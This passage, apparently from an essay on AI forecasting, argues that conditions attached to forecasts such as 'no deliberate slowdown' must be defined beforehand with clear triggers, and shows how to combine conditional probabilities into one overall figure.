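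The conditions attached to a forecast need the same discipline. In August 2026 the team said its forecasts assumed AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for other slowdowns, such as government intervention. But the team hadn't thought much about the question, and some members had assumed no such slowdowns, so it is unclear how closely its older and newer medians can be compared. The November forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the same post urged companies to pause. The condition is reasonable because, without it, the forecast would be counted as wrong if companies heeded the warning and paused.

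An undefined condition like "unless governments intervene" lets the forecaster excuse nearly any miss, since governments are always doing something about AI. A condition should count only if the forecaster wrote it down beforehand, along with what would trigger it and whether the forecast would then be void. For example, a forecaster could write, "This forecast is void if, before July 2027, a law or treaty stops the three leading AI companies from training larger models for at least six months." A new safety test that delays one product by a few weeks wouldn't qualify.

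Readers also need to know how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance if there is no slowdown and 10% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

Someone who hears only the 60% will think that the event is more likely than not, which the forecaster doesn't believe.
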